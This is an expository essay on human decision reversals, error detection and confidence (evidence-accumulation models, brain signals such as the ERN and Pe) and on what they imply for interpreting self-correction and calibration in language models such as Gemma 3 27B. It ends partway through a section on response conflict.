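# What the neuroscience of human changes of mind implies for AI self-monitoring

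## Confidence, error monitoring and the parts of a language model

Error monitoring means tracking whether one's own responses are correct, without outside feedback, and using the result. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, mostly with quick, simple choices in which people sometimes make mistakes and then notice them. Large language models sometimes write as if they monitor their errors too, and since 2023 a growing number of researchers have asked whether they do. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the work on metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, which includes error monitoring). They found no shared definition of metacognition and an open dispute over whether models monitor themselves or only mimic people who do.

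Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, sat people at a robotic handle and showed them a cloud of dots, some of which drifted left or right together while the rest moved at random. Once participants had decided on the direction, they pushed the handle to a target 20 cm away on the left or the right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting place. Most movements ran straight to a target, but on a fraction of trials the hand set off towards one target and then swerved to the other. A virtual wedge just beyond the starting place forced the hand to pass on one side or the other, so a wobbly path could not count as a reversal. Participants made these reversals without being told anything after they set off and with no dots left on the screen.

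Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, report that swerves in this kind of task go from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. People also swerve without time pressure. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients who answered with a mouse in their own time redirected it to the other target on about 10% of trials, though the display was still on the screen while they answered.

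Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it writes "Sydney", then "wait, that is wrong", then "Canberra". This looks much like the swerve of the hand: the model commits to an answer, reverses without any outside correction, and ends with a better one. But the model learned to write from human text, which is full of people correcting themselves. It could have picked up "wait" like any other phrase, and might write it as often after right answers as after wrong ones. What would have to be true of the model for its "wait" to be the same sort of event as the swerve?

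Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, set that question aside. They argue that for managing risk, it matters whether a model's confidence predicts its accuracy, whatever process produces the confidence. This is reasonable as long as the model operates under the conditions in which it was tested. The process matters when conditions change, because a learned phrase and a signal that tracks errors are likely to fail in different situations.

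### Confidence, detection and change of mind

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, write it as

confidence = P(a = d | X, a)

where a is the choice, d is the true state of the world, and X is the internal evidence available to the chooser. Confidence in this sense is always about a response. A person who has picked "left" and now thinks the dots probably went right has low confidence, however sure he or she is about the dots.

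Error detection is the judgement that a particular response was wrong. Error monitoring is the ongoing process that produces such judgements, along with graded doubts that never lead to one. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people made a difficult brightness judgement in a hurry and then reported whether they had erred. Financial incentives encouraged them to report errors freely in some blocks and sparingly in others. Their reports were consistent with a continuous scale from certainly right to certainly wrong, with a cut-off for reporting an error that shifted with the incentives.

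In a change of mind, the chooser replaces a committed answer with a different one. Fleming and Daw treat both error detection and change of mind as cases where the chosen option now seems less likely to be right than an alternative. With two options, that means confidence in the chosen one is below 0.5. The threshold is different for an open question, because an answer with a 0.4 chance of being right may still be the best one available.

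People and language models sometimes change a wrong response without having detected the error. In an eye-movement task that Yeung and Summerfield discuss, people corrected all of their errors but noticed only about half of them. Something similar happens in a language model. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals are open to researchers. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked for a yes-or-no judgment of whether it was correct, and asked the question again. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had just judged incorrect, and 27% of the wrong answers it had just judged correct. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time.

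### Scoring a hundred answers

The same experiment supplies the numbers for explaining how researchers score self-judgement. Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Scaled to a hundred answers and rounded to whole ones, that comes to:

| | Endorsed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 74 | 2 | 76 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 8 | 24 |
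| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The obvious score is the number of correct verdicts, 74 plus 8, or 82 out of 100. That is only 6 more than the 76 an answerer would score by endorsing everything without looking.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements about faint stimuli, splits the record into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. Response bias, written c, is the general leaning towards one verdict. Let H be the share of right answers endorsed and F the share of wrong answers endorsed. Then

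d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.68) about 0.47, so d′ comes to 1.59 and c to −1.26. Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67 and −1.34. The conversion is steep near 100%, where half a percentage point shifts z by more than a tenth, so rounded rates give only a rough answer.

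A d′ of zero would mean that Gemma's verdicts carried no information about correctness. Its negative c means that it leans strongly towards "yes". An answerer with the same d′ of 1.67 and no bias would endorse about 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of the hundred answers, it would catch 19 of the 24 errors, where Gemma caught 8, but it would also reject about 15 correct answers. Gemma's low catch rate in the table is therefore largely due to its threshold for saying "yes". *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* defends separating ability from bias in confidence ratings too, because people can choose to use the top or the bottom of a scale, and a measure of ability should not change when they do.

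Computing d′ from an answerer's own right and wrong answers assumes that the internal signal follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that this assumption is tolerable for judgements about a stimulus but known to be false for judgements about one's own responses, so bias still affects the score. Gemma's d′ of 1.67 is therefore a useful but imprecise summary.

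AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not assume bell curves. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives 76 × 24 = 1,824 such pairs. Gemma endorsed the right answer and rejected the wrong one in 592 of them and did the opposite in 32. The remaining 1,200 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.65. Yes-or-no verdicts lose information because they produce so many ties. When Kumaran and colleagues used the graded confidence that Gemma had stated earlier, the AUROC was 0.74.

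Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate of success. When a well-calibrated person or model is 80% confident in its answers, about 80% of them are right. Researchers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

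Good sensitivity does not guarantee good calibration. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who attaches 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the person is very overconfident. Conversely, an answerer who attached 76% confidence to each of the hundred answers in the table would have perfect calibration but an AUROC of exactly 0.5. In a milder case, confidence computed from Gemma's output probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than the model's stated confidence (0.76 against 0.74) but a worse calibration error (0.20 against 0.13).

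Training can change these scores without making a model better at the task. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence that matched how consistently it answered the same question when asked repeatedly. On school mathematics problems, its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, but its accuracy hardly changed across the test sets.

A harder problem is that AUROC tends to rise as performance on the task improves. Someone guessing at random can't tell their correct answers from their wrong ones, because the correct ones are luck. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ on the task gives the share of the available information that reached the ratings. For three models on three two-way text judgements, Servajean and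 Servajean found ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the same nine cases, AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with task sensitivity, which is a good reason not to compare AUROCs between tasks of different difficulty. The correction suits two-way choices but works poorly for open questions like Gemma's trivia.

### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and the numbers in it activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the stream holds 5,376 numbers for each token and passes through 62 layers.

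In these models, information moves between tokens through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The post-answer position is the first token after a model's answer, which is often a line break (hence the papers' abbreviation PANL, for post-answer newline). The activations there can depend on the question and the whole answer, but not on a request for a confidence rating that comes afterwards. If a judgement of the answer is present at that token, the model formed it before it read the request.

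*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that rely on this fact and one of its consequences. Since the tokens up to a given point determine the activations there, a researcher can paste a model's earlier answer back into the prompt and recover the internal state the model had when it first produced that answer. Researchers cannot do this with the participants in the dots experiment. The participants' evidence was gone when the hand moved, whereas a model can attend to the question for as long as the conversation fits in its input.

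At the last layer, the unembedding converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Both of these Google DeepMind studies produced the answers with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. Log-probability confidence is calculated from these probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the pair is 0.72. To avoid penalising long answers, researchers often average the logarithms instead, which here corresponds to about 0.85 per token. Verbal confidence is what the model states, in words or numbers, when someone asks how confident it is. The two measures can differ, and the difference is relevant to whether confidence is a reading of the signal that produced the choice (a first-order account) or comes from a partly independent evaluation of it (a second-order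 account).

### Probes, steering and patching

Researchers train linear probes to find out what a model's activations contain. They record the residual stream at one token and one layer for thousands of answers and label each answer, for example as endorsed or rejected. They then fit a simple classifier that gives a weight to each of the 5,376 numbers in the recorded residual stream, and test it on answers left out of the fitting. If the probe predicts the labels of those answers, the activations contain information about the labels that a linear classifier can read.

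However, it is the researcher who reads this information with the probe, and the model itself may not use it. Tree rings similarly record past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use the record. A probe with thousands of numbers to draw on may also detect something that is only correlated with the label, such as the difficulty of the question. Showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention.

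Activation steering is the more direct kind. The researcher finds a direction in activation space that separates, for example, high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, adds a multiple of it while the model runs, and observes the effect on the output. In the study of verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues did this over 200 trials. Adding the high-confidence direction at the post-answer position raised the confidence that Gemma then stated, and adding the low-confidence direction lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Adding the same directions one token later had no effect. Steering shows that the output responds to a direction, but not quite that the model relies on that direction when it runs normally, because a large enough addition can force a model into states it would never reach without intervention.

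Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, so it uses states that the model does produce. A common design damages the input and then restores one piece at a time. In the study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer that Gemma was supposed to check by replacing its token embeddings with averages. Over 1,000 questions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the undamaged activations at layer 30, only at the post-answer position, and d′ rose to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

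The next token gave a different result, which best illustrates why decoding information from a model is not enough to show that the model uses it. Probes at that token could also predict whether Gemma would endorse its answer, but restoring the undamaged activations there recovered nothing at any layer. The information was present, but this test found no evidence that Gemma used it.

Two variants of patching are common. In a swap, the researcher copies activations from one question into a run on another. When Kumaran and colleagues moved the post-answer state of a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, Gemma stated lower confidence in the same answer. Swaps between two high-confidence trials served as the control. In an ablation, the researcher overwrites activations with an average to see what the model loses without them. A null result from ablation needs careful interpretation.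 Overwriting the post-answer position alone left Gemma's error detection intact, but overwriting it together with the last token of the answer impaired error detection more at the middle layers than overwriting that last token alone. This suggests that the two positions carry the same signal and that either can substitute for the other.

### Three senses of "analogue"

A claim that language models have a counterpart to human error monitoring can be a claim about behaviour, about computation or about physical implementation.

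A model matches human behaviour if it rejects its wrong answers more often than its right ones and its revisions improve its answers overall. Gemma already meets a weak version of this standard, since self-correction raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. A positive d′ shows that something in the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but this could be just a signal of how hard the question is, without any evaluation of the particular answer.

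The strictest standard would require a language model to have the same physical implementation as the brain. In people, an electrical signal appears over the front and middle of the scalp within about 100 milliseconds of a mistake, and Yeung and Summerfield trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex. A transformer has no such region, but that is only weak evidence about whether it can check an answer.

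Sameness of computation lies between these, and whether a language model monitors its own errors is mostly a question about computation. Two systems perform the same computation if their internal quantities are related in the same way. For error monitoring, this means that evidence leads to a choice, a further process evaluates the choice, and the result governs what happens next. Fleming and Daw describe their theory at this level and don't specify the neural wiring. The signal behind confidence may run in parallel with the signal behind the choice, come from the same neurons a little later, or be a noisy copy. Their equations apply equally well to one person judging another's decision. This generality makes it possible to compare brains with transformers, but it also makes matches easy to find, because a loose enough description of "evaluating a choice" fits many systems. The comparison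 is therefore informative only where a theory predicts a particular pattern that could have failed to appear.

The model that wrote "Sydney" would be doing the same computation only if its state just after the answer depended on how well the answer fit the question, and if that state affected whether "wait" came next. Researchers can test for this effect by patching in the corresponding state from a run in which the model answered correctly, which should make "wait" less likely. If "wait" appeared just as often, that would count against the state having any effect on it.

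## How people reverse a decision just after making it

When a person's hand swerves to the other target after the dots have vanished, the second choice is usually better than the first. This is odd, because the information that corrected the mistake should have been able to prevent it. *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) proposed a simple explanation. The brain needs a few tenths of a second to process what the eyes see, so the last part of the evidence is still being processed when the person commits to a choice, but it can still redirect the hand.

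### Adding up evidence until a bound

Their explanation extends bounded evidence accumulation, a standard model of quick choices. Dots that mostly move at random give unreliable evidence from moment to moment. Even if the overall drift is to the right, more dots may go left for an instant. The model therefore assumes that the brain keeps a running total, x, which evidence for "right" raises and evidence for "left" lowers. Over a short time step Δt, the total changes like this:

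x(t + Δt) = x(t) + μΔt + ε√Δt

Here ε is a new random number drawn from a standard bell curve at each step, and μ is the average rate at which evidence comes in. μ = kC, where k is the person's sensitivity to motion and C is the strength of the motion, positive for right and negative for left. Strength, or coherence, is the probability that any given dot moves with the drift.

The total starts at zero. If it reaches +B, the person chooses right, and if it reaches −B, the person chooses left. These two levels are the decision bounds. When the dots drift right, the probability of a correct choice and the average decision time are

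P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μB))

average time = (B/μ) tanh(μB)

A higher bound makes choices slower and more accurate. With μB = 1, for example, 88% of choices are correct. Doubling the bound raises that to 98%, but each choice takes about two and a half times as long.

In the standard model, evidence stops accumulating when it reaches the bound. Resulaj and colleagues let it continue, and added a change-of-mind bound and a deadline. If the total reaches the change-of-mind bound before the deadline, the person reverses the decision. Otherwise, the first choice stands.

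Suppose the dots drift right and the decision bounds are at +10 and −10. An unlucky run of evidence takes the total to −10, so the hand starts moving left. The change-of-mind bound is at +2, so the late evidence has to add up to +12 before the deadline to reverse the decision.

| Late evidence | Total afterwards | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| +7 | −3 | Left (wrong) |
| +11 | +1 | Left (wrong) |
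| +14 | +4, having passed +2 | Right (correct) |

With late evidence of +11, the total now favours right, but the person still goes left. How much accuracy this loses depends on how informative the total is. At a motion strength where μB = 1, the accuracy formula with +1 in place of B gives "right" a 55% chance of being correct. Confidence in "left" should therefore be 45%, yet the person does not reverse. At the change-of-mind bound of +2, "right" has a 60% chance of being correct. If people reversed as soon as the total crossed zero, their reversals would do as much harm as good, so the bound has to lie beyond zero for reversals to improve accuracy.

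This process can correct a wrong first choice without identifying it as an error. Late evidence comes from the same dots, so on average it points in the true direction of motion. It therefore tends to push the total towards the change-of-mind bound after a wrong choice and away from it after a correct one. The process only has to keep track of which bound the total reached first.

### Evidence that arrives too late for the first choice

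Resulaj and colleagues tested the model on three people, who each made 1,500 choices after at least 500 practice trials. Participants could watch the dots for up to two seconds, and the dots vanished when the hand moved. Motion strength ranged from zero, where the dots moved randomly, to about 51%. To check that they weren't counting wobbles as reversals, the researchers also ran 400 trials in which all the dots moved together, and found only two reversals by their criterion, both obvious lapses. In the main experiment, most reversals corrected an error, though some replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. All three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start.

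The researchers estimated that 300 to 400 milliseconds of each reaction time was not spent deciding. Recordings from monkeys suggest that the motion takes roughly 220 milliseconds to affect the neurons that accumulate evidence, and that a decision takes about 80 milliseconds to start a movement. Because the dots stay on until the hand moves, the brain still receives the last 300 to 400 milliseconds of motion, but too late to affect the first choice.

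A further analysis tested this without relying on the model. Two displays of the same strength are never identical, because the random dots favour one side or the other at different moments. The researchers measured these chance fluctuations on every trial. Early fluctuations tended to agree with the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little relation to it. When people reversed their choice, however, the late fluctuations favoured the side they ended up choosing. This is good evidence because the fluctuations were random and outside the participants' control. It also counts against the explanations that people were reconsidering what they had seen earlier or correcting a slip of the hand, since in either case the last dots would not be expected to matter.

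The researchers then compared several rules for using the late evidence. Someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible would wait for all of it and then pick the side the total favoured. This rule predicted too many reversals and put them all at the end of the evidence, but some hands turned earlier. A change-of-mind bound with a deadline fitted better for all three participants. The fitted distance from the first bound to the change-of-mind bound was between B and 2B, as in the example, where the distance is 12 and B is 10. So people needed more than an even balance of evidence to reverse their choice. Resulaj and colleagues suspect this is because turning an arm in mid-movement takes effort, especially late in the movement.

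The model also explains why people correct errors most often at intermediate motion strengths. Weak motion rarely supplies enough late evidence to reach the far bound, and very strong motion produces few errors to correct. Across motion strengths, the model accounted for 63% to 85% of the variance in the rate of correcting reversals, depending on the participant, and 76% to 99% in the rate of harmful ones.

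Two variations gave results consistent with the model. In one, participants had to start moving when they heard a beep, rather than when they decided they had seen enough. They still based their first choice on early motion and used later motion to revise it. In the other, two participants worked more slowly. Their first choices became more accurate and they reversed less often, as the model predicts when the decision bounds are higher. Three participants are very few for estimating how often people in general change their minds, but the large number of trials let the researchers test the model on each person separately.

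### Confidence from the same evidence

The running total might also explain confidence, but its size at the moment of choice can't distinguish a good choice from a bad one, because the total is always at the bound then. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* shows this in simulations. When the simulated observer based its confidence on the evidence accumulated by the time it chose, its confidence distinguished right from wrong choices no better than chance. Accumulating evidence for longer after the choice generally improved the distinction.

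Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, avoid the obstacle by using a race between two running totals of evidence, one for each direction. The winning total is at its bound when the choice occurs, but the losing total may be close or far behind. A slow decision also suggests weak evidence. The losing total and the decision time together give the probability that the choice is correct.

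Participants reported choice and confidence in a single movement. The left and right sides each had two targets. The safe target gave one point for a correct answer and took one away for an error, while the risky target gave two points and took away three. The risky target has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct is above two thirds. The researchers analysed data from four participants, who switched to the risky target at estimated probabilities between 0.71 and 0.78, so they were slightly cautious.

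As before, the dots vanished when the hand moved, and the hand sometimes changed course. Participants revised their direction, their confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, and they revised confidence more often than direction. The revisions were again related to chance fluctuations in the dots. When people moved from low to high confidence, the late motion had supported their initial choice. When they moved from high to low, it had gone against that choice, and more strongly so when they also reversed direction. In the worked example, late evidence of +7 doesn't change the choice, but a person who could also report confidence would have reason to lower their confidence.

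To reproduce these revisions, the researchers let the same accumulation run for another 0.24 to 0.40 seconds, depending on the participant. The model needed no separate process for judging the choice, though the match was imperfect. For instance, it predicted too much confidence at the weakest motion strength.

The participants' final confidence distinguished right from wrong first choices better than their initial confidence did. If the researchers had asked for confidence only after the choice, as most experiments do, they would have found that it contained information the choice lacked. They might then have concluded that a separate evaluation produced this information, as in the second-order account, but a few hundred milliseconds of additional evidence accumulation were enough. Similarly, if a language model's stated confidence predicts its errors better than its answer probabilities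 do, the difference could come from a separate evaluation of the answer or from more of the processing that produced it.

### Reversals without new evidence

People sometimes reverse a decision even after they have probably processed all the evidence, which suggests that late evidence does not cause every reversal. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020), eleven people each completed 2,400 trials. They saw dots for a fixed 800 milliseconds and were told to answer with a computer mouse only after the dots had gone. They reversed on 3% of trials.

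Some participants started moving before the dots disappeared, so the experiment did not entirely exclude late evidence. The movement began after the dots had disappeared on 82% of the trials with a reversal. On 72% of those trials, the cursor turned more than 450 milliseconds after the disappearance, which earlier work suggests is too late for delayed evidence to be the cause. About 59% of the reversals are therefore difficult to attribute to motion that participants had seen but not yet processed. Late evidence could have contributed to the rest.

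In this experiment, people reversed mostly after slow first responses. In earlier experiments, they tended to reverse after fast ones, which fits the idea that they had moved before taking in all the evidence.

Atiya and colleagues explain this with a model of a neural circuit. Two groups of neurons, one for left and one for right, excite themselves and inhibit each other, so normally one wins and the other falls silent. A third group monitors uncertainty. From 600 milliseconds after the dots appear, it adds up the activity of the two competing groups and sends the same amount of excitation back to both. If the competition lasts long, this feedback becomes strong. The circuit then loses its two stable states, "left" and "right", and drifts towards a single state of indecision. As the feedback fades, the two stable states return and the competition resumes. Random noise in the circuit can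 now let the other group win, and if the hand is already moving, it reverses direction.

In this account, uncertainty reopens the decision but doesn't indicate which answer is right, because the feedback excites both groups equally. Any improvement in accuracy has to come from information about the motion that the circuit still holds. Participants' behaviour suggests that such information was sometimes available. When they reversed, their final choice was correct more often than chance at motion strengths of 12.8% and 25.6%, in the middle and upper part of the range. "No new evidence" therefore means that nothing new came from the screen, although the brain may still have been processing what it had already taken in.

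An older model helps show what the feedback contributes. Albantakis and Deco (2011), in *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, simulated two competing groups of neurons without a group that monitors uncertainty. After they adjusted the settings by hand, the network reproduced the main results of Resulaj and colleagues, including how the reversal rate depended on difficulty. But when the motion input ended at the first decision, reversals became very unlikely. In that network at least, competition between neurons is not enough to produce the late reversals that Atiya and colleagues observed.

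The case for uncertainty feedback is weaker than the case for late evidence, because it rests on the timing of the reversals and a qualitative match between model and data. Atiya and colleagues did not ask their participants how confident they were, so they inferred uncertainty from the model. Their model also produces reversals only after slow responses, while people occasionally reversed after fast ones. Both accounts could be right. Late evidence explains reversals by people who respond quickly while the display is still running, and uncertainty feedback is a plausible explanation of reversals after the evidence should have run out. Researchers could test whether chance fluctuations in motion just before the dots disappear from a fixed-length display predict late reversals. If they did not, delayed evidence would be unlikely to be the cause.

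### Brain activity after a choice

Brain recordings show that a signal resembling the accumulation of evidence can continue after a response. In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 28 people, concentrating on a positive voltage over the top and back of the head. This voltage climbs while a person is deciding and reaches about the same height by the time they respond, whether they respond early or late. It climbs faster before fast responses, as a running total of evidence would if people responded when it reached a fixed level.

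Participants saw colour words in coloured type and had to press a button quickly unless the word matched its colour or repeated the previous word. They wrongly pressed on 43% of the trials where they should have held back, and reported 68% of these errors by pressing a second button. Half of the reports came at least 560 milliseconds after the word had left the screen. The voltage faded after correct presses and unnoticed errors. After errors that participants went on to report, it kept climbing and reached a fixed height just before the report. The faster it climbed, the sooner the report came.

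Murphy and colleagues' findings differ from what van den Berg and colleagues propose. Before the first response, the voltage rose whichever way the evidence pointed. Afterwards it rose only when people were about to report an error, as if the brain had begun to collect evidence specifically for the conclusion that the press was a mistake. Murphy and colleagues also found a second signal, a slow rhythm over the front and middle of the head. When this rhythm was stronger, people reported errors faster, partly because the voltage climbed faster. The rhythm began to predict the speed of the report about 350 milliseconds before the voltage did. They conclude that evidence from the senses is not the only input to the accumulation that follows the first response.

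Fleming (2016), in *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, suggests that both studies could be right. Van den Berg and colleagues measured corrections to a movement in progress, whereas Murphy and colleagues measured reports of a completed error. An error signal from the frontal cortex may matter more for reporting completed errors. The button task is only indirect evidence about reversals, because nobody could take back the first press. It is more direct evidence about how people recognise errors, for which other electrical signals and the second-order account are also relevant.

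In both of these experiments, the researchers had to infer what evidence the brain was processing after the choice. In *Neural mediators of changes of mind about perceptual decisions* (2018), Fleming, van der Putten and Daw controlled that evidence by showing a second burst of dots after people had chosen. The new dots always moved in the same direction as the first ones, but the strength of the motion varied. Participants then rated the probability that their first choice had been correct. Stronger new motion lowered their confidence when that choice had been wrong and raised it when it had been right. Among the 22 people scanned, confidence fell below 50% on 18.4% of trials with strong new motion and 14.8% of trials with weak new motion.

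To use the new dots in this way, the brain has to convert evidence about the world into evidence about its own choice. Suppose the new dots triple the odds that the motion is rightward. The odds of having been correct then triple for someone who chose right and fall to a third of their previous value for someone who chose left. A brain area that responded only to motion would respond the same way in both cases.

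Activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, which lies towards the back of the frontal lobes near the midline, increased with the strength of the new motion after errors and decreased with it after correct choices. It showed no such relation to the evidence from before the choice. Activity in the outer part of the anterior prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, followed the confidence that people finally reported, even when they now thought they had been wrong. It also accounted statistically for part of the link between the new evidence and the reported confidence. The researchers paid participants for accurate ratings, so someone who was sure of having made an error could still expect a good reward. This let the researchers separate confidence from expected reward. The results suggest that the first region tracks evidence about the choice and the second turns it into a judgement.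 But brain scans only show correlations, so they can't establish that either region is necessary.

Electrodes inside the brain give much better timing. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* reports recordings from 24 patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to plan surgery. The analyses include 21 of them. These patients redirected the mouse on about 10% of trials, while the dots were still on the screen. In the pre-supplementary motor area, a midline region that helps to prepare movements, activity was related to confidence only before the choice. In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, the relation continued well after the choice. For 13 of 15 patients, a model in which evidence kept accumulating after the choice fitted behaviour better than one in which it stopped.

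The division between the two regions is tentative, because no patient had enough responsive electrodes in both for the researchers to test the difference directly. The main neural analysis also covers only correct trials, because just 6 of 102 responsive recording sites distinguished correct choices from errors. It is therefore better evidence of how the brain forms confidence in correct choices than of how it detects errors. Fourteen patients had enough reversal trials to analyse. Activity in several regions, including these two, built up before a reversal much as it did before a first choice, which suggests that the patients were making a second decision. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers analysed only the sites with the clearest signs of accumulation, perhaps because there were too few reversals.

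In the newest of these experiments, Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026, *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*) asked 34 volunteers which of two circles was larger and how confident they were. They then showed the same circles again and asked for a new decision. Allowing for the difference in size between the circles, people changed their answer on 12.0% of trials when their initial confidence had been high and on 20.5% when it had been low. When the analysis also accounted for whether the first answer was correct, an increase of one standard deviation in confidence reduced the odds of a change by about a third.

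Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda take this to mean that confidence influences the second decision independently of the evidence. However, they controlled for what was on the screen, and the same two circles can make a stronger impression on one occasion than on another. If the first look leaves the running total of evidence close to zero, confidence will be low, and a second look can easily reverse the decision. Simple accumulation of evidence would therefore produce the same pattern.

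Brain scans showed activity in three neighbouring regions along the midline of the frontal lobes. One was more active when people were more confident in their first decision, and another when they changed their answer. The third, between them, was active in both cases, and modelling of the connections suggested that it links the other two. But most changes of answer also corrected errors, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the activity reflected detecting an error or deciding to switch.

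### Reversals that depend on memory or values

Resulaj and colleagues state that their model does not cover every change of mind. It cannot explain how people correct an error caused by confusing which response goes with which stimulus. It would also need additions to explain reversals that draw on memory or apply new values to the decision. For example, a person who first names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then remembers Canberra is using information from memory, not from the last 300 milliseconds of a display.

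These reversals are the most like those of a language model. When Gemma changed its answer to a trivia question, it was receiving no late evidence from outside. The new answer had to come from facts the model had learned in training, or from weighing them differently.

Van den Berg and colleagues suspect that the mechanism extends to such cases. They speculate that memories could serve as further samples of evidence, and that explaining these cases will require a better understanding of how memory and decisions interact, but not a fundamentally different link between evidence and confidence. This is hard to test in people because researchers have no record of what comes to mind when someone thinks again about a capital city. With moving dots, they know what was on the screen at every moment and can work out which parts of it affected the first choice and which affected the reversal. Researchers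 can also record every activation in a language model, so they can look for information that was already present when the model answered but affected only its later revision.

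## How people recognise their own errors without feedback

People often notice their own mistakes, although late evidence can also reverse a decision without their noticing one. In *Error correction time without external error signals* (1966), the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt studied people making rapid choices by pressing keys. They often followed a wrong press with the right one without being told of the mistake. On average, these corrections were faster than ordinary correct responses. If people had to feel the wrong key go down and then decide again, a correction would take at least as long as any other response. The processing behind the corrections must therefore have started before or very soon after the wrong press.

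A fast correction doesn't prove that the person knew about the error, because people sometimes correct errors they never notice. In later experiments, researchers therefore asked people to report their errors and looked for brain activity that differed between the errors they reported and those they missed.

### Brain responses to an error

Most of these experiments record brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of the response and average them, which cancels activity unrelated to the response. Two waves stand out in the averaged recordings after an error.

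The error-related negativity (ERN) is a negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp that peaks within 100 milliseconds of a mistake. A smaller version follows correct responses (Boldt, 2015, *Metacognition in Decision Making*). The error positivity (Pe) is a slower positive wave further back on the head. It typically peaks 200 to 600 milliseconds after the choice (Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy, 2021, *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*).

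Only the Pe is reliably linked to awareness of an error. Desender and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to look away from a target that appeared suddenly. People often look at the target by mistake, sometimes without realising it. The Pe was much larger after errors that participants reported than after errors they missed, while the ERN was about the same size after both. Later experiments have repeatedly confirmed the result for the Pe.

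Results for the ERN are mixed. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, it tended to be larger after errors that people noticed. Some other experiments that found this difference used stimuli that were hard to see. Someone who barely saw the stimulus has little basis for either an early error signal or a later report of the error, so the ERN could differ between noticed and unnoticed errors even if it played no part in noticing them.

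The Pe might result from becoming aware of an error, or it might be part of the process that leads to awareness. In Murphy and colleagues' colour-word experiment, the Pe climbed to a fixed height just before people reported an error, which suggests that it leads up to the report. Similarly, when financial incentives encouraged people to report errors sparingly, their reported errors came with a larger Pe, as if people had waited for stronger evidence. Desender and colleagues conclude that the Pe reflects the gathering of evidence for an error, a process that may or may not end in awareness.

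### Conflict between responses

*Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* lists three explanations of the earlier wave, the ERN: a mismatch between the intended response and the actual one, a conflict between responses, and a signal that things have gone worse than expected. The mismatch explanation raises the question of why the brain produced the wrong response if it already had the right one available for comparison.

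Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen explained how people recognise their own errors without feedback in *The neural basis of error detection* (2004), using a model of response conflict. In the model, each of two possible responses has its own unit, and the units inhibit each other. Conflict is proportional to the product of their activities, so it is high only when both are active.

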